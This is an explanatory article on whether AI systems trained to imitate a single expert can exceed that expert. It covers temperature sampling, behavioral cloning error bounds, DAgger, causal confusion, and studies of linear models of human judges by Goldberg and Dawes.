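# Whether an AI model copied from a single expert can exceed that expert

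## What does it mean for a copy to exceed its expert?

Engineers can build an AI system to reproduce the skill or advice of one particular person. Some fit a formula to a doctor's past diagnoses, or train a neural network on a chess player's recorded moves. Others take a language model, a program trained on many other people's writing to produce text, give it a coach's books and tell it to answer as the coach would. The resulting system is a copy, and the person is its source expert. People want copies mostly because the expert is busy or expensive. It is less clear whether a copy could also be better than the expert, partly because "better" has several meanings, and a copy can be better in one sense and worse in another.

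### The basic terms

Suppose a dermatologist looks at photographs of moles and decides whether to order a biopsy for each one. She orders a biopsy for 80% of the melanomas that are dark and ragged, but for only 10% of those that are pale and look harmless to her. Those habits are her policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which may fix one action for each state or give every possible action a probability. Her policy, like most people's, gives probabilities.

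Imitation learning means training a system on examples of what an expert did. In the simplest version, behavioral cloning, the program trains on pairs, here a photograph and her decision, until it can predict the decision from the photograph. No one gives the program the 80% figure, but its training data includes a thousand dark melanomas, 800 marked "biopsy" and 200 marked "leave", and a prediction of 80% fits that record best. The program therefore learns approximately her policy without learning which moles were cancer.

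Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes it from imitation learning by what the learner sees. A teacher model can provide its probability for each option in a case, say 80% biopsy and 20% leave, while an expert's record shows only the choice. People also use "distillation" loosely for copying a person, but the dermatologist has no such probabilities to provide.

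A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is, regardless of what the expert would have done. In the example, the laboratory supplies the reward, which is one point for a melanoma caught and none for a melanoma missed. A real clinic would also subtract something for needless biopsies. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial, strengthening the decisions that earn more reward. Gammelli and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning typically requires someone to define the reward in advance, while imitation learning does not need one because it assumes that the expert's behavior is already good. Doing without a reward is convenient, but it leaves the system with no way to distinguish the expert's good decisions from her bad ones.

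The trained copy assigns a probability to each option, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, it picks each option with the probability it assigned. Lower temperatures make the most likely option even more likely to be picked. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. An 80–20 split becomes about 94–6 at temperature 0.5 and 99.9–0.1 at temperature 0.2. Near temperature zero, the copy almost always picks the most likely option.

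Whether a copy exceeds its expert can depend on the mix of cases in the test. If a test contains 90 dark melanomas and 10 pale ones, and a dermatologist catches on average 72 of the dark ones and 1 of the pale ones, she averages 73 in all. A perfect copy at temperature 1 also averages 73. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that exact imitation cannot exceed its expert. Near temperature zero, the same copy catches all 90 dark melanomas and no pale ones, so its score rises from 73 to 90 although it has learned nothing new about skin. If the test instead contains 10 dark melanomas and 90 pale ones, the dermatologist averages 17 and the low-temperature copy catches 10.

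### Four meanings of "exceed"

The plainest meaning is a higher average score on the expert's own task. Zhang and colleagues give it a formal version. They take the average reward a policy earns over a set of test cases, and speak of transcendence when a model trained only to imitate earns more than the best of its sources:

R(copy) > max R(source)

where R is the average reward and the maximum runs over everyone who supplied training data. With a single source the maximum is just that person's own average. The copy that catches 90 melanomas to the dermatologist's 73 passes.

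A copy might instead deliver the expert's best performance every time, which would be valuable because an expert can do much better on a good day than on a bad one. This is different from low temperature, which delivers the expert's *usual* answer. Her usual answer is also her best for dark melanomas, but for pale ones her best answer is the biopsy she orders one time in ten, which a low-temperature copy never orders. To get her best answer for pale melanomas, something has to distinguish the rare good decision from the common bad one, and her record alone is not enough to do that.

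A copy can also exceed its expert in volume, by handling more cases, faster or at lower cost. Most practical imitation learning aims at this. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that the learner is not generally meant to produce better solutions than the expert. The advantages they list include that nobody has to be present when a decision is needed and that, where the expert is itself a slow algorithm, the trained network can be faster and can take on problems too large for the original. A copy of the dermatologist that read ten thousand photographs overnight would find far more melanomas than she does, while missing the same proportion of them.

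Finally, a copy could find good answers that the expert would never have found. For example, it might detect melanoma from a faint texture that she had never found meaningful, in moles she would always leave alone. Her decisions don't reflect that knowledge, so the copy would have to learn it from something else, such as a reward or other people's data.

A higher average on the same cases is greater skill, more or less by definition. New answers also count if they are good, and they are what people usually have in mind when they ask whether a machine has gone beyond its teacher. Steadiness counts because it raises the average, but the gain is limited, since even a perfectly steady copy gives only answers that the expert already gives some of the time. Volume does not count as skill. Someone can use it to get better results by generating many attempts and keeping the best, but the skill then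 depends on the method of choosing, which an imitator does not get from the examples it copies.

### Random and systematic error

How much a copy can gain from being more consistent than its expert depends on the kind of mistakes the expert makes. If the dermatologist sees the same photograph of a melanoma twice, some months apart, and misses it only once, the miss was a random error, one that varies between occasions even though the situation is the same. If she misses it both times, and would go on missing it, the error is systematic. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman makes much the same distinction in the Science Friday interview *A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2022), where he defines bias as an average error that is not zero and noise as variability. He gives the example of a judge, who is not the same in the morning as in the afternoon.

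Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) ran this test on real experts in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They had 72 fingerprint examiners each rejudge 25 pairs of prints about seven months after first judging them, without telling the examiners that the pairs were repeats. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. In the first round, the examiners had wrongly ruled out a match on 226 of the retested pairs, and they repeated 68 of those errors (30.1%) in the second. The retest also included four false matches. The examiners repeated none of them, but four is too few to support a conclusion.

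The 30% repeat rate suggests a mixture of random and consistent errors. These examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared in the first test, so if the errors had fallen evenly by chance, only about one in eleven would have recurred. The higher rate means that some pairs, or some examiners, were prone to the same mistake. Still, most errors did not recur. Of the 226 errors, 97 became "inconclusive", 14 became a verdict that the print was of no value, and only 47 became the correct match. A copy that always gave an examiner's usual answer would probably avoid many of these errors, but often by declining to answer.

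Kahneman says that algorithms are free of noise because they give the same answer each time they are given the same problem. This is true of a fixed formula and of a copy sampled near temperature zero, but not of a copy sampled at temperature 1, which reproduces the expert's inconsistency. Imitation alone doesn't remove a systematic error from either kind of copy, because the error is part of what the copy learned to predict.

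The line between the two kinds of error also depends on what information the copy receives. Suppose the dermatologist misses dark melanomas mainly at the end of a long clinic. To a program that receives only the photographs, those misses look random, and a low temperature removes them. If the record includes the hour, the program can learn to predict "leave" for these melanomas at six in the evening. It will then copy the mistakes she makes when tired, so the extra data can make it a closer copy of her but worse at diagnosis.

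### One source, many sources, and a persona on a base model

Reports that a model has outperformed "the expert" are hard to interpret without knowing who the expert was. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, following common usage, use the word for any number of proficient agents taken together. It can therefore refer to at least three different situations.

In one case, all the copy's information about the task comes from one expert and the model's design. Examples are a formula fitted to one judge's past ratings and a network trained from scratch only on one doctor's decisions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at a low enough temperature, such a copy beats an idealized expert who gives a best answer most of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the options. The proof relies heavily on the errors being random, so it doesn't cover consistent errors such as the dermatologist's trouble with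 pale melanomas.

Training on many people changes the problem, because a bias that is systematic in one person can be random across a group. Kahneman mentions judges who are especially severe with young defendants and others who are especially severe with old ones. Each judge errs in a fixed direction, but pooling their sentences partly cancels the errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect by training a small language model on text from simulated experts. Each expert had its own version of a large set of invented facts, with a fixed share of them wrong. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, because the experts' errors were spread over many different wrong answers while their correct answers agreed. A copy of any one of those experts could hardly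 have exceeded 20%, since each expert repeated the same false beliefs every time.

A crowd also has more knowledge between them than any one member has. Lawyers write more about law and cryptographers more about ciphers, so a model trained on both can answer each question roughly as the relevant specialist would. Abreu and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model is trained to mimic a group of people rather than one person. So when such a model does better than any individual it learned from, that is little evidence of what a copy of one individual could do.

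The third situation, the one most people now meet, combines the other two. A developer takes a base model trained on many people's work and adds one person's manner and views as a persona. Commercial clones of coaches and therapists are usually made this way, as are some chess programs. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network on 1.07 billion online games by many players, continued the training on games between stronger ones, and then made 14 versions, each tuned to the games of a single top player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) likewise starts from a model of whole populations of players and adapts it to individuals. Badanin reports that one system, Maia4All, can model a player from as few as 20 games. Nobody could learn chess from so few games, so most of the skill must already be in the base model, though the player's games can add preferences and perhaps some characteristic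 mistakes.

If a persona copy does better than its source, the improvement may come from the thousands of other people whose data trained the base model. When a clone of a family doctor recognizes a rare tropical disease, the doctor's data may have contributed nothing to the diagnosis. Comparing the clone with the same base model without the persona, as well as with the person, would help show where the improvement came from.

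### A score that the expert does not set

None of these comparisons works if the expert's own answers are the standard. If a test scores the dermatologist's copy by how often it agrees with her, the copy that orders biopsies for all the dark melanomas loses a point each time it catches one she missed. The best possible score comes from matching all her answers, so no copy can exceed her on this test.

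Some good research tests how closely a model matches a person, because it asks whether the model can reproduce that person's answers, not whether it can improve on them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers, and had it predict that person's replies to further questions. The simulations matched 72.8% of the answers on a standard social survey. The people themselves, asked again two weeks later, matched 79.5% of their own. The gap between these figures measures likeness, and the second figure measures how consistent people are, but neither measures whether their answers were wise. In games played for real money, the simulations' choices were closer than the participants' own to those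 that maximize earnings. Park and colleagues count this as a distortion, which it is for their purpose. Higher earnings alone don't make the simulations' choices better, since a person who shares money with a stranger has not necessarily made a mistake. To show that a copy exceeds its expert, a score has to be independent of the expert's answers and still measure what the expert was trying to do.

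Making a clone more skilled can make it less like its expert. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that over the long run a faithful clone should match the whole distribution of a person's possible responses. By that standard, the dermatologist's clone should miss one dark melanoma in five, and lowering its temperature helps patients but makes it less faithful. In the chess work, Badanin measures likeness and skill separately. Badanin tests likeness by how often a player's model chooses the move the player made in games held back from training, and rates the general models' playing strength from their results against a fixed chess engine.

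Every chess game has a result that can be used to score both the copy and the expert, and laboratory tests provide a similar outside standard for diagnosing moles. Even then, both should see the same cases with the same information, since a dermatologist who normally examines patients in person is at a disadvantage with photographs. Other judgments have no outside standard. Ulery and colleagues knew for certain which prints came from the same finger, but not whether a smudged print held enough detail to justify any conclusion, so they relied on the collective judgment of other examiners. This is a reasonable substitute when nothing better exists, but it measures agreement with the profession, so a copy that had learned to see something the whole profession overlooks would score poorly.

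## Why would a faithful copy be no better than its expert, and often worse?

A perfect copy of the dermatologist, sampled at temperature 1, gets the same average score as she does. This result depends on several assumptions, and when a copy scores higher than its source, it is usually because one of them fails. Many copies that score lower do so for the same reason.

### The ceiling

Training penalizes a copy for giving a low probability to what the expert actually did. The usual penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave to the expert's choice. If the dermatologist orders a biopsy for 80% of dark melanomas, and the copy predicts a biopsy with probability q, its average penalty is

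−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.526 at q = 0.7, 0.500 at q = 0.8 and 0.545 at q = 0.9, with its minimum at exactly 0.8. A copy that ordered the biopsy 99% of the time would serve patients better, but its penalty would be 0.93, so training would pull it back toward her miss rate.

A policy's average reward is calculated by multiplying each answer's probability by its reward, adding up the results for each case, and averaging over the cases. Two policies with the same probabilities must therefore have the same average reward. This also holds for tasks with many steps, if a whole sequence of actions counts as one answer.

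With several experts, the copy learns the average of their probabilities, and because the score is a weighted sum, averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

R(copy) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k ≤ max R(expert)

A copy of three dermatologists who catch 73, 65 and 60 melanomas out of 100 catches 66, their average, which is better than two of them but worse than the best. The copy never scores higher than every expert, whatever the experts and the test (Zhang and colleagues, Proposition 1). A copy of a single expert ties with that expert, because the average is that expert's own score.

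The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern in it. It also assumes every kind of case has some chance of appearing in training, and that each case goes to an expert picked at random. Zhang and colleagues note that if some experts answer certain cases more often than others, a mixture might beat its best member. The proof also requires the copy to sample at temperature 1 and learn without a reward. With limited data, the copy can be worse or better. Too few examples make it inaccurate, but a deliberately simple model may smooth out some of the expert's inconsistency.

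### How small errors compound

Mistakes can build on each other in driving because each turn of the wheel changes what the driver sees next, whereas a wrong answer about one mole doesn't affect the next photograph. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain almost no examples of what to do near the edge. If the copy drifts a little, it encounters views that were rare or absent in its training, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

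Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the copy's error rate in the situations the expert visits, and let each step cost at most 1. Then

cost(copy) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

The square appears because, in the worst case, a mistake ruins the step where it happens and every step after it. A mistake at the first step ruins T steps, one at the second ruins T − 1, and so on. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected loss is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2. If all the mistakes fall at the first step, the expected loss can reach T²ε.

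On a task of 100 steps, a copy with a 1% error rate would make one mistake per run on average if its mistakes had no consequences. If it never recovered from its first mistake, 63% of runs would go wrong somewhere and the average run would have about 37 bad steps. On a task of 10 steps, the same copy would average about half a bad step, so a task ten times as long has about 70 times as many bad steps. The bound is loose here, since it allows all 100 steps to be bad. Ross and colleagues also quote a milder example, in which a second slip can cancel the first. That example's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps for this copy.

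How much worse the copy does depends largely on whether its mistakes are recoverable. Suppose the expert could take over after any wrong action and limit the extra loss to u, and the copy has error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues prove that the total extra loss over T steps is then at most uTε. If u is 3, a copy with a 1% error rate loses at most 3 steps in 100.

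Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), aims to make the copy accurate in those situations. The expert first performs the task, and a program trains a copy on the recording. The copy then performs the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The program adds these corrections to the old data and trains a new copy on everything, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developers keep whichever copy does best in a separate test.

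Ross and colleagues trained a model to copy a person's steering in a kart-racing game. Plain behavioral cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed the person recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the copy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the plain copy often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one.

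DAgger needs an expert to answer a great many questions, so it can't be used to copy the dead and is hard to use to copy busy people. It also doesn't raise the limit on the copy's performance, since the corrections are still the expert's own choices. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets some of the benefit without asking the expert anything further. It looks up the recorded situations most similar to the current one and bases its action on what the expert did in them. The system did 15–46% better than standard cloning on a range of simulated control and robotics tasks.

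### Does the length of the task really matter?

For more than a decade, many researchers took the T² bound to mean that plain cloning was a poor method for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was too pessimistic. The old bound takes the error rate per step as given, whereas they asked how well a copy will perform after training on n recorded runs. They assume that training minimizes log loss and that the model is capable of representing the expert's policy exactly. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

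reward lost ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the most reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn a point, R grows with length and the loss grows in proportion, but not with the square. If a run simply succeeds or fails, length makes no difference, provided that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as most do.

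The proof compares whole runs. If the copy would match the expert from start to finish in 99% of the expert's runs, then 99% of the copy's own runs also match what the expert would have done, and the other 1% can lower its average score by at most 1% of R. Longer runs give the copy more chances to go wrong, but longer recordings also give it more examples to learn from. So a copy trained on 1,000-step recordings should have a much lower error rate per step than one trained on the same number of 100-step recordings.

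In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not significantly increase the copy's losses. The conditions were favorable, because each expert was a neural network and its copy had the same architecture. A network may not be able to represent a human expert exactly. When it can't, the remaining error can still grow with the length of the task, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds little hope, in the worst case, of an efficient training method that does much better. People are also inconsistent. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the task's length when every step earns reward.

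Under their assumptions, questioning the expert has no general advantage over recordings, yet methods like DAgger often do better in practice. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It considers an expert who would perform well except for random slips, and a copy that tries to beat the real expert by matching the expert *without* the slips. From recordings alone, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the expert slips on 10% of steps, only about one 100-step run in 38,000 is free of slips, so the recordings hardly ever include the later part of a clean run. If the copy acts and the same error-prone expert comments on each situation it reaches, the number needed grows at most with about the square of the length. Removing random errors is therefore much easier for single judgments, like the dermatologist's,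 than for long tasks in which each slip changes what comes next.

Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are continuous quantities, such as forces, which a copy can approximate but not match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when a copy has a smooth, deterministic policy, its errors on its own runs can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. More varied demonstrations can prevent it, and committing to several actions at a time helps in the paper's simulations. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings avoids the problem in general.

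### When the expert saw something the copy cannot see

In the ceiling argument, the copy and the expert had the same information, but real experts often have more than their copies. Imagine 100 moles that look the same in photographs. The dermatologist asks each patient whether the mole has changed, orders biopsies for the 30 who say yes, and finds all 10 melanomas. For a copy that receives only the photographs, the best prediction is a 30% chance of biopsy for every mole. At temperature 1, it orders about 30 biopsies at random and finds 3 melanomas on average. Near temperature zero, it orders none. More photographs would not help, because 30% is already the correct prediction.

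In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues studied this gap with simulated walking bodies. The experts received the body's exact state, while the copies received only the last three camera images. Copying worked about as well as reinforcement learning from images when the body moved predictably, but fell behind as the researchers added random noise to its movements. In their theoretical model, this kind of randomness can leave an error that no amount of training removes. They also found that experts trained with extra noise could produce better copies than experts trained for the actual conditions, partly because their actions were easier to predict from the images.

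An expert who already knows the facts has no reason to look for them. A family doctor who has known a patient for twenty years doesn't ask about allergies, so a copy trained on their conversations has no examples of asking, even though it needs the answer. Song and colleagues describe this as a well-documented failure of copying better-informed experts. Correcting it requires training on something besides the expert's behavior.

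Even when the expert and the copy have the same camera view, the expert may be responding to an earlier moment. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) examined human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot tasks and found that a person's action was easiest to predict from the view ten steps earlier. Copies that acted on a delayed view also succeeded at least as often as copies that planned several actions at once.

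### Copying a cue instead of a cause

A copy can also do worse because it has too much information. Suppose the dermatologist draws a pen circle around each mole she decides to biopsy, and a nurse photographs the moles afterwards. A program can predict her decisions almost perfectly from the circles. It will also do very well on photographs held back from training, since those moles were marked the same way. But it will recommend leaving a new patient's mole alone if nobody has marked it.

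de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A copy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver well but is useless on the road. A copy with the dashboard hidden has to rely on the pedestrian ahead. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, which compared two copies with the same architecture. One of them also received the car's recent path:

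| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the expert's data (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The copy that predicted the expert better drove worse. Collision counts varied widely between runs, but the other measures also showed it doing worse. De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately in several simple games and control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, this made the copy better at predicting held-out moves but worse at playing. Closely matching the expert's past decisions is therefore weak evidence that a copy will perform well.

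A copy is especially likely to rely on recent actions as a cue because people usually continue what they are doing. According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), the most frequent form of the problem is a copy that repeats the previous action. For instance, a self-driving copy may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and then never pull away.

Finding the real causes requires an experiment. The method of de Haan and colleagues trains one network that can ignore any chosen set of inputs, then tests which sets work, either by questioning the expert or by letting the copy act and measuring its reward. Questioning the expert this way took far fewer queries than DAgger. Neither test is possible with old recordings alone. Researchers still disagree about whether confused causes or unfamiliar situations better explain the copy's failures. *Deploying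 Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved under either explanation. Apart from questioning the expert during training, which is demanding, it reports that each known case has needed its own fix and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

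## Can a statistical model of one person judge better than that person?

The proof that a copy cannot exceed its expert assumes that the copy reproduces the expert's inconsistency. A formula fitted to the expert's judgments usually doesn't. If a dermatologist rates a mole 7 out of 10 for suspicion on Monday and gives an identical one 5 on Friday, a formula based on the moles' measurements has to give both the same rating, probably about 6. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a formula "judgmental bootstrapping". The formula learns from one person's judgments and receives no outcomes, so any improvement has to come from those judgments, the choice of information or the form of the formula.

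### Early attempts

In 1923 Henry Wallace published an article about what goes on in a corn judge's mind. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the study Wallace relied on. A researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the eventual crop, then fitted a formula to a typical expert's ratings. The formula matched the experts' ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. It also showed that the experts gave too much weight to ear length. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts were, so we can't tell from the study whether the formula did better.

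In 1961, Yntema and Torgerson compared people's judgments with linear models of those judgments, which used weighted sums of the features people saw. They showed six people 180 ellipses that varied in size, shape and color, each with a "worth" calculated by a hidden rule. The participants practiced for 11 days, learning the right answer after each guess, and on the twelfth day judged all the ellipses without feedback. According to Armstrong, their judgments had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true worth, while the models averaged 0.89. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) The models did better even though the hidden rule multiplied the features in pairs, which a weighted sum can only approximate.

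### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tried the method on a real clinical problem. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, each with a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. All had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that produces a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience saw only the profiles and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

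Goldberg then fitted a linear regression to each clinician's ratings:

predicted rating = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b₁₁X₁₁

The X's are the patient's 11 scores. The regression sets the constant a and the weights b₁ to b₁₁ so that the predictions are as close as possible to that clinician's ratings. It doesn't use the diagnoses. Goldberg used them only afterwards, to test whether the clinician's ratings or the formula's predictions correlated better with them. The diagnoses were also human judgments, but they were based on more extensive information than the profiles, and the 29 clinicians had no part in making them.

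The clinicians' average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28, and their models' average was 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the clinician they were based on, and the other four fell short by about 0.01 at most. The best model scored 0.43, higher than both the clinician it was based on (0.36) and the best clinician (0.39).

The advantage also appeared with patients the models had not been fitted to. When Goldberg fitted each model to half the patients and tested it on the other half, the model beat the clinician in 86% of the comparisons. That fell to 79% when he used one-seventh of the patients (123) for fitting, and to 72% with one-tenth (86). At the clinic where the clinicians had been most accurate, all 29 models beat their clinicians when Goldberg fitted and tested them on the same 200 patients, but only 62% did when he fitted the 11 weights to about 33 patients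 and tested them on the rest.

### Where the gain comes from

An equation from the psychology of judgment divides a judge's accuracy into parts. Psychologists call it the lens model equation, because they picture the available information, or cues, as a lens through which the judge sees the outcome:

rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. The table defines the other terms and gives Goldberg's figures for the typical clinician and for the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings.

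| Term | Meaning | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Correlation between the predictions of the judge's linear model and those of the best linear model of the outcome | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | Correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained in the outcome and in the judgments | 0.08 | 0.13 |
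| rₐ | Accuracy of the judgments | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| rₘ | Accuracy of the judge's model, equal to G · Rₑ | 0.31 | 0.33 |

G measures how closely predictions made with the judge's weights match those made with the right weights. C is above zero when the judge picks up a real pattern that a weighted sum can't express, such as a score that matters only when another score is high.

For the typical clinician, the first part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.241. The second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.046. They add up to 0.287, slightly above the reported 0.28 because each term is an average over 29 people. A linear model predicts itself perfectly, so its Rₛ is 1 and the second part disappears. That leaves 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31.

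Replacing the clinician with the model raises accuracy by 0.072 because the model is perfectly consistent, but lowers it by 0.046 because the clinician's valid nonlinear judgments are lost. The net gain is only about 0.03. Among 181 patients in one of the seven samples, the nonlinear part was unusually valuable (C was 0.19), and the typical clinician was more accurate than the model (0.20 versus 0.13).

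Modeling did not improve the average of all 29 clinicians for the same reason. When 29 people rate the same patient, most of their random errors cancel, so the average was already consistent (Rₛ was 0.89) and a model could add only about 0.036 to its accuracy. Averaging had also made the clinicians' shared nonlinear insights easier to detect, and removing those insights lowered accuracy by about 0.052, for a net drop from 0.35 to 0.33. The plain average was still more accurate than the typical single clinician's model, but 29 people must judge every case to produce it.

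### How well the result holds up

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks and 1,110 models. The average gain, measured as the model's correlation with the outcome minus the judge's, was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. For novices, mostly students, the average was 0.12. For experts it was 0.03, the same as Goldberg's figure, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Because that interval includes zero, the evidence that models improve on experts is weaker than the overall average suggests.

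Kaufmann and Wittmann write that models did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their tables show gains in 35, no difference in 6 and losses in 11. The largest losses came when clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, where the models' correlations were 0.14 to 0.19 lower. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the models made no difference. After adjusting for measurement error and similar problems, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimated a gain of 0.23, with experts now benefiting more than novices. This figure estimates what better measurement would show and covers a somewhat different set of tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much experts gain.

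Armstrong's earlier review of 11 studies is more favorable to the models, with eight wins, one loss and two ties. In one of the wins, 13 managers estimated how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year, and models of the managers reduced the average error by 6.4%. The two reviews sometimes differ on the same study. For managers who selected life insurance agents, Armstrong counts a tie with a negligible gain, whereas Kaufmann and Wittmann list a loss of 0.08.

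The result can also depend on how the researcher prepares the data. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 44.4 companies correctly and their models 43.3, and 77% of the officers beat their models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the financial ratios were highly skewed, which a weighted sum handles badly. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' answers had not changed, so the first models had lost partly because they were poor copies.

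### Would any weights do?

Goldberg's explanation was that a model keeps the expert's policy and discards the random error. Dawes, who named the method bootstrapping, at first believed much the same. He thought a person might weigh aptitude, past performance and motivation sensibly but apply those weights badly when tired, bored or suffering from a headache, and that a model would recover the sensible weights. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes wrote "I was wrong" about this explanation.

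Dawes had asked an assistant to build linear models with random weights. The assistant first arranged every cue so that a higher value pointed to a higher value of the outcome, and then drew the size of each weight at random. They made 10,000 such models for each set of data. The 1979 paper gives these average correlations with the outcome:

| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
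|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of students, judged earlier by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Worth of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

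Models with random weights beat the judges in four of the five tasks and tied with them in the other. A model can therefore outperform a person without using that person's weights.

A model of the judge and a model with random weights are equally consistent, so comparing them shows whether the judge's weights contributed anything. The judge's weights did better on the ellipses, where the participants had practiced with feedback for 11 days, but were ahead by only 0.01 on Goldberg's data. They did about as well as random weights for the Illinois students and clearly worse for the Oregon students and the admissions committee. The committee's own score of 0.19 is the least reliable figure in the table because it rests on only 23 students, all of whom the committee had already admitted. Equal weights beat the average model of the judge in every case.

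Random weights can do this well because the exact weights often matter little. Suppose X and Y are two uncorrelated cues on the same scale. One formula, X + 2Y, gives Y twice the weight of X, and another, 2X + Y, does the reverse. Their outputs still have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as school grades and test scores might, the correlation between the outputs rises to 0.93. Many different formulas therefore rank people in much the same order, as long as each cue counts in the right direction.

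In the lens model equation, a linear model's accuracy is G times Rₑ, the accuracy of the best weights, so G is the model's accuracy divided by Rₑ. On Goldberg's data, G is about 0.65 for random weights, 0.68 for the typical clinician's and 0.74 for equal weights. The typical clinician's weights were hardly better than random ones, despite years of clinical experience. On the admissions data, the committee's G is only 0.46, compared with 0.72 for random weights.

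These are averages, however, and some clinicians did know more than the direction of each score. Judging from Goldberg's figures, about 11 of the 29 clinicians' models did better than equal weights, and the best scored 0.43, against 0.34 for equal weights. But those clinicians are hard to identify without knowing the outcomes. Goldberg found that consistency did not predict accuracy, and that agreement with the group did not predict it reliably, because the models of unusual clinicians were either much better or much worse than the rest.

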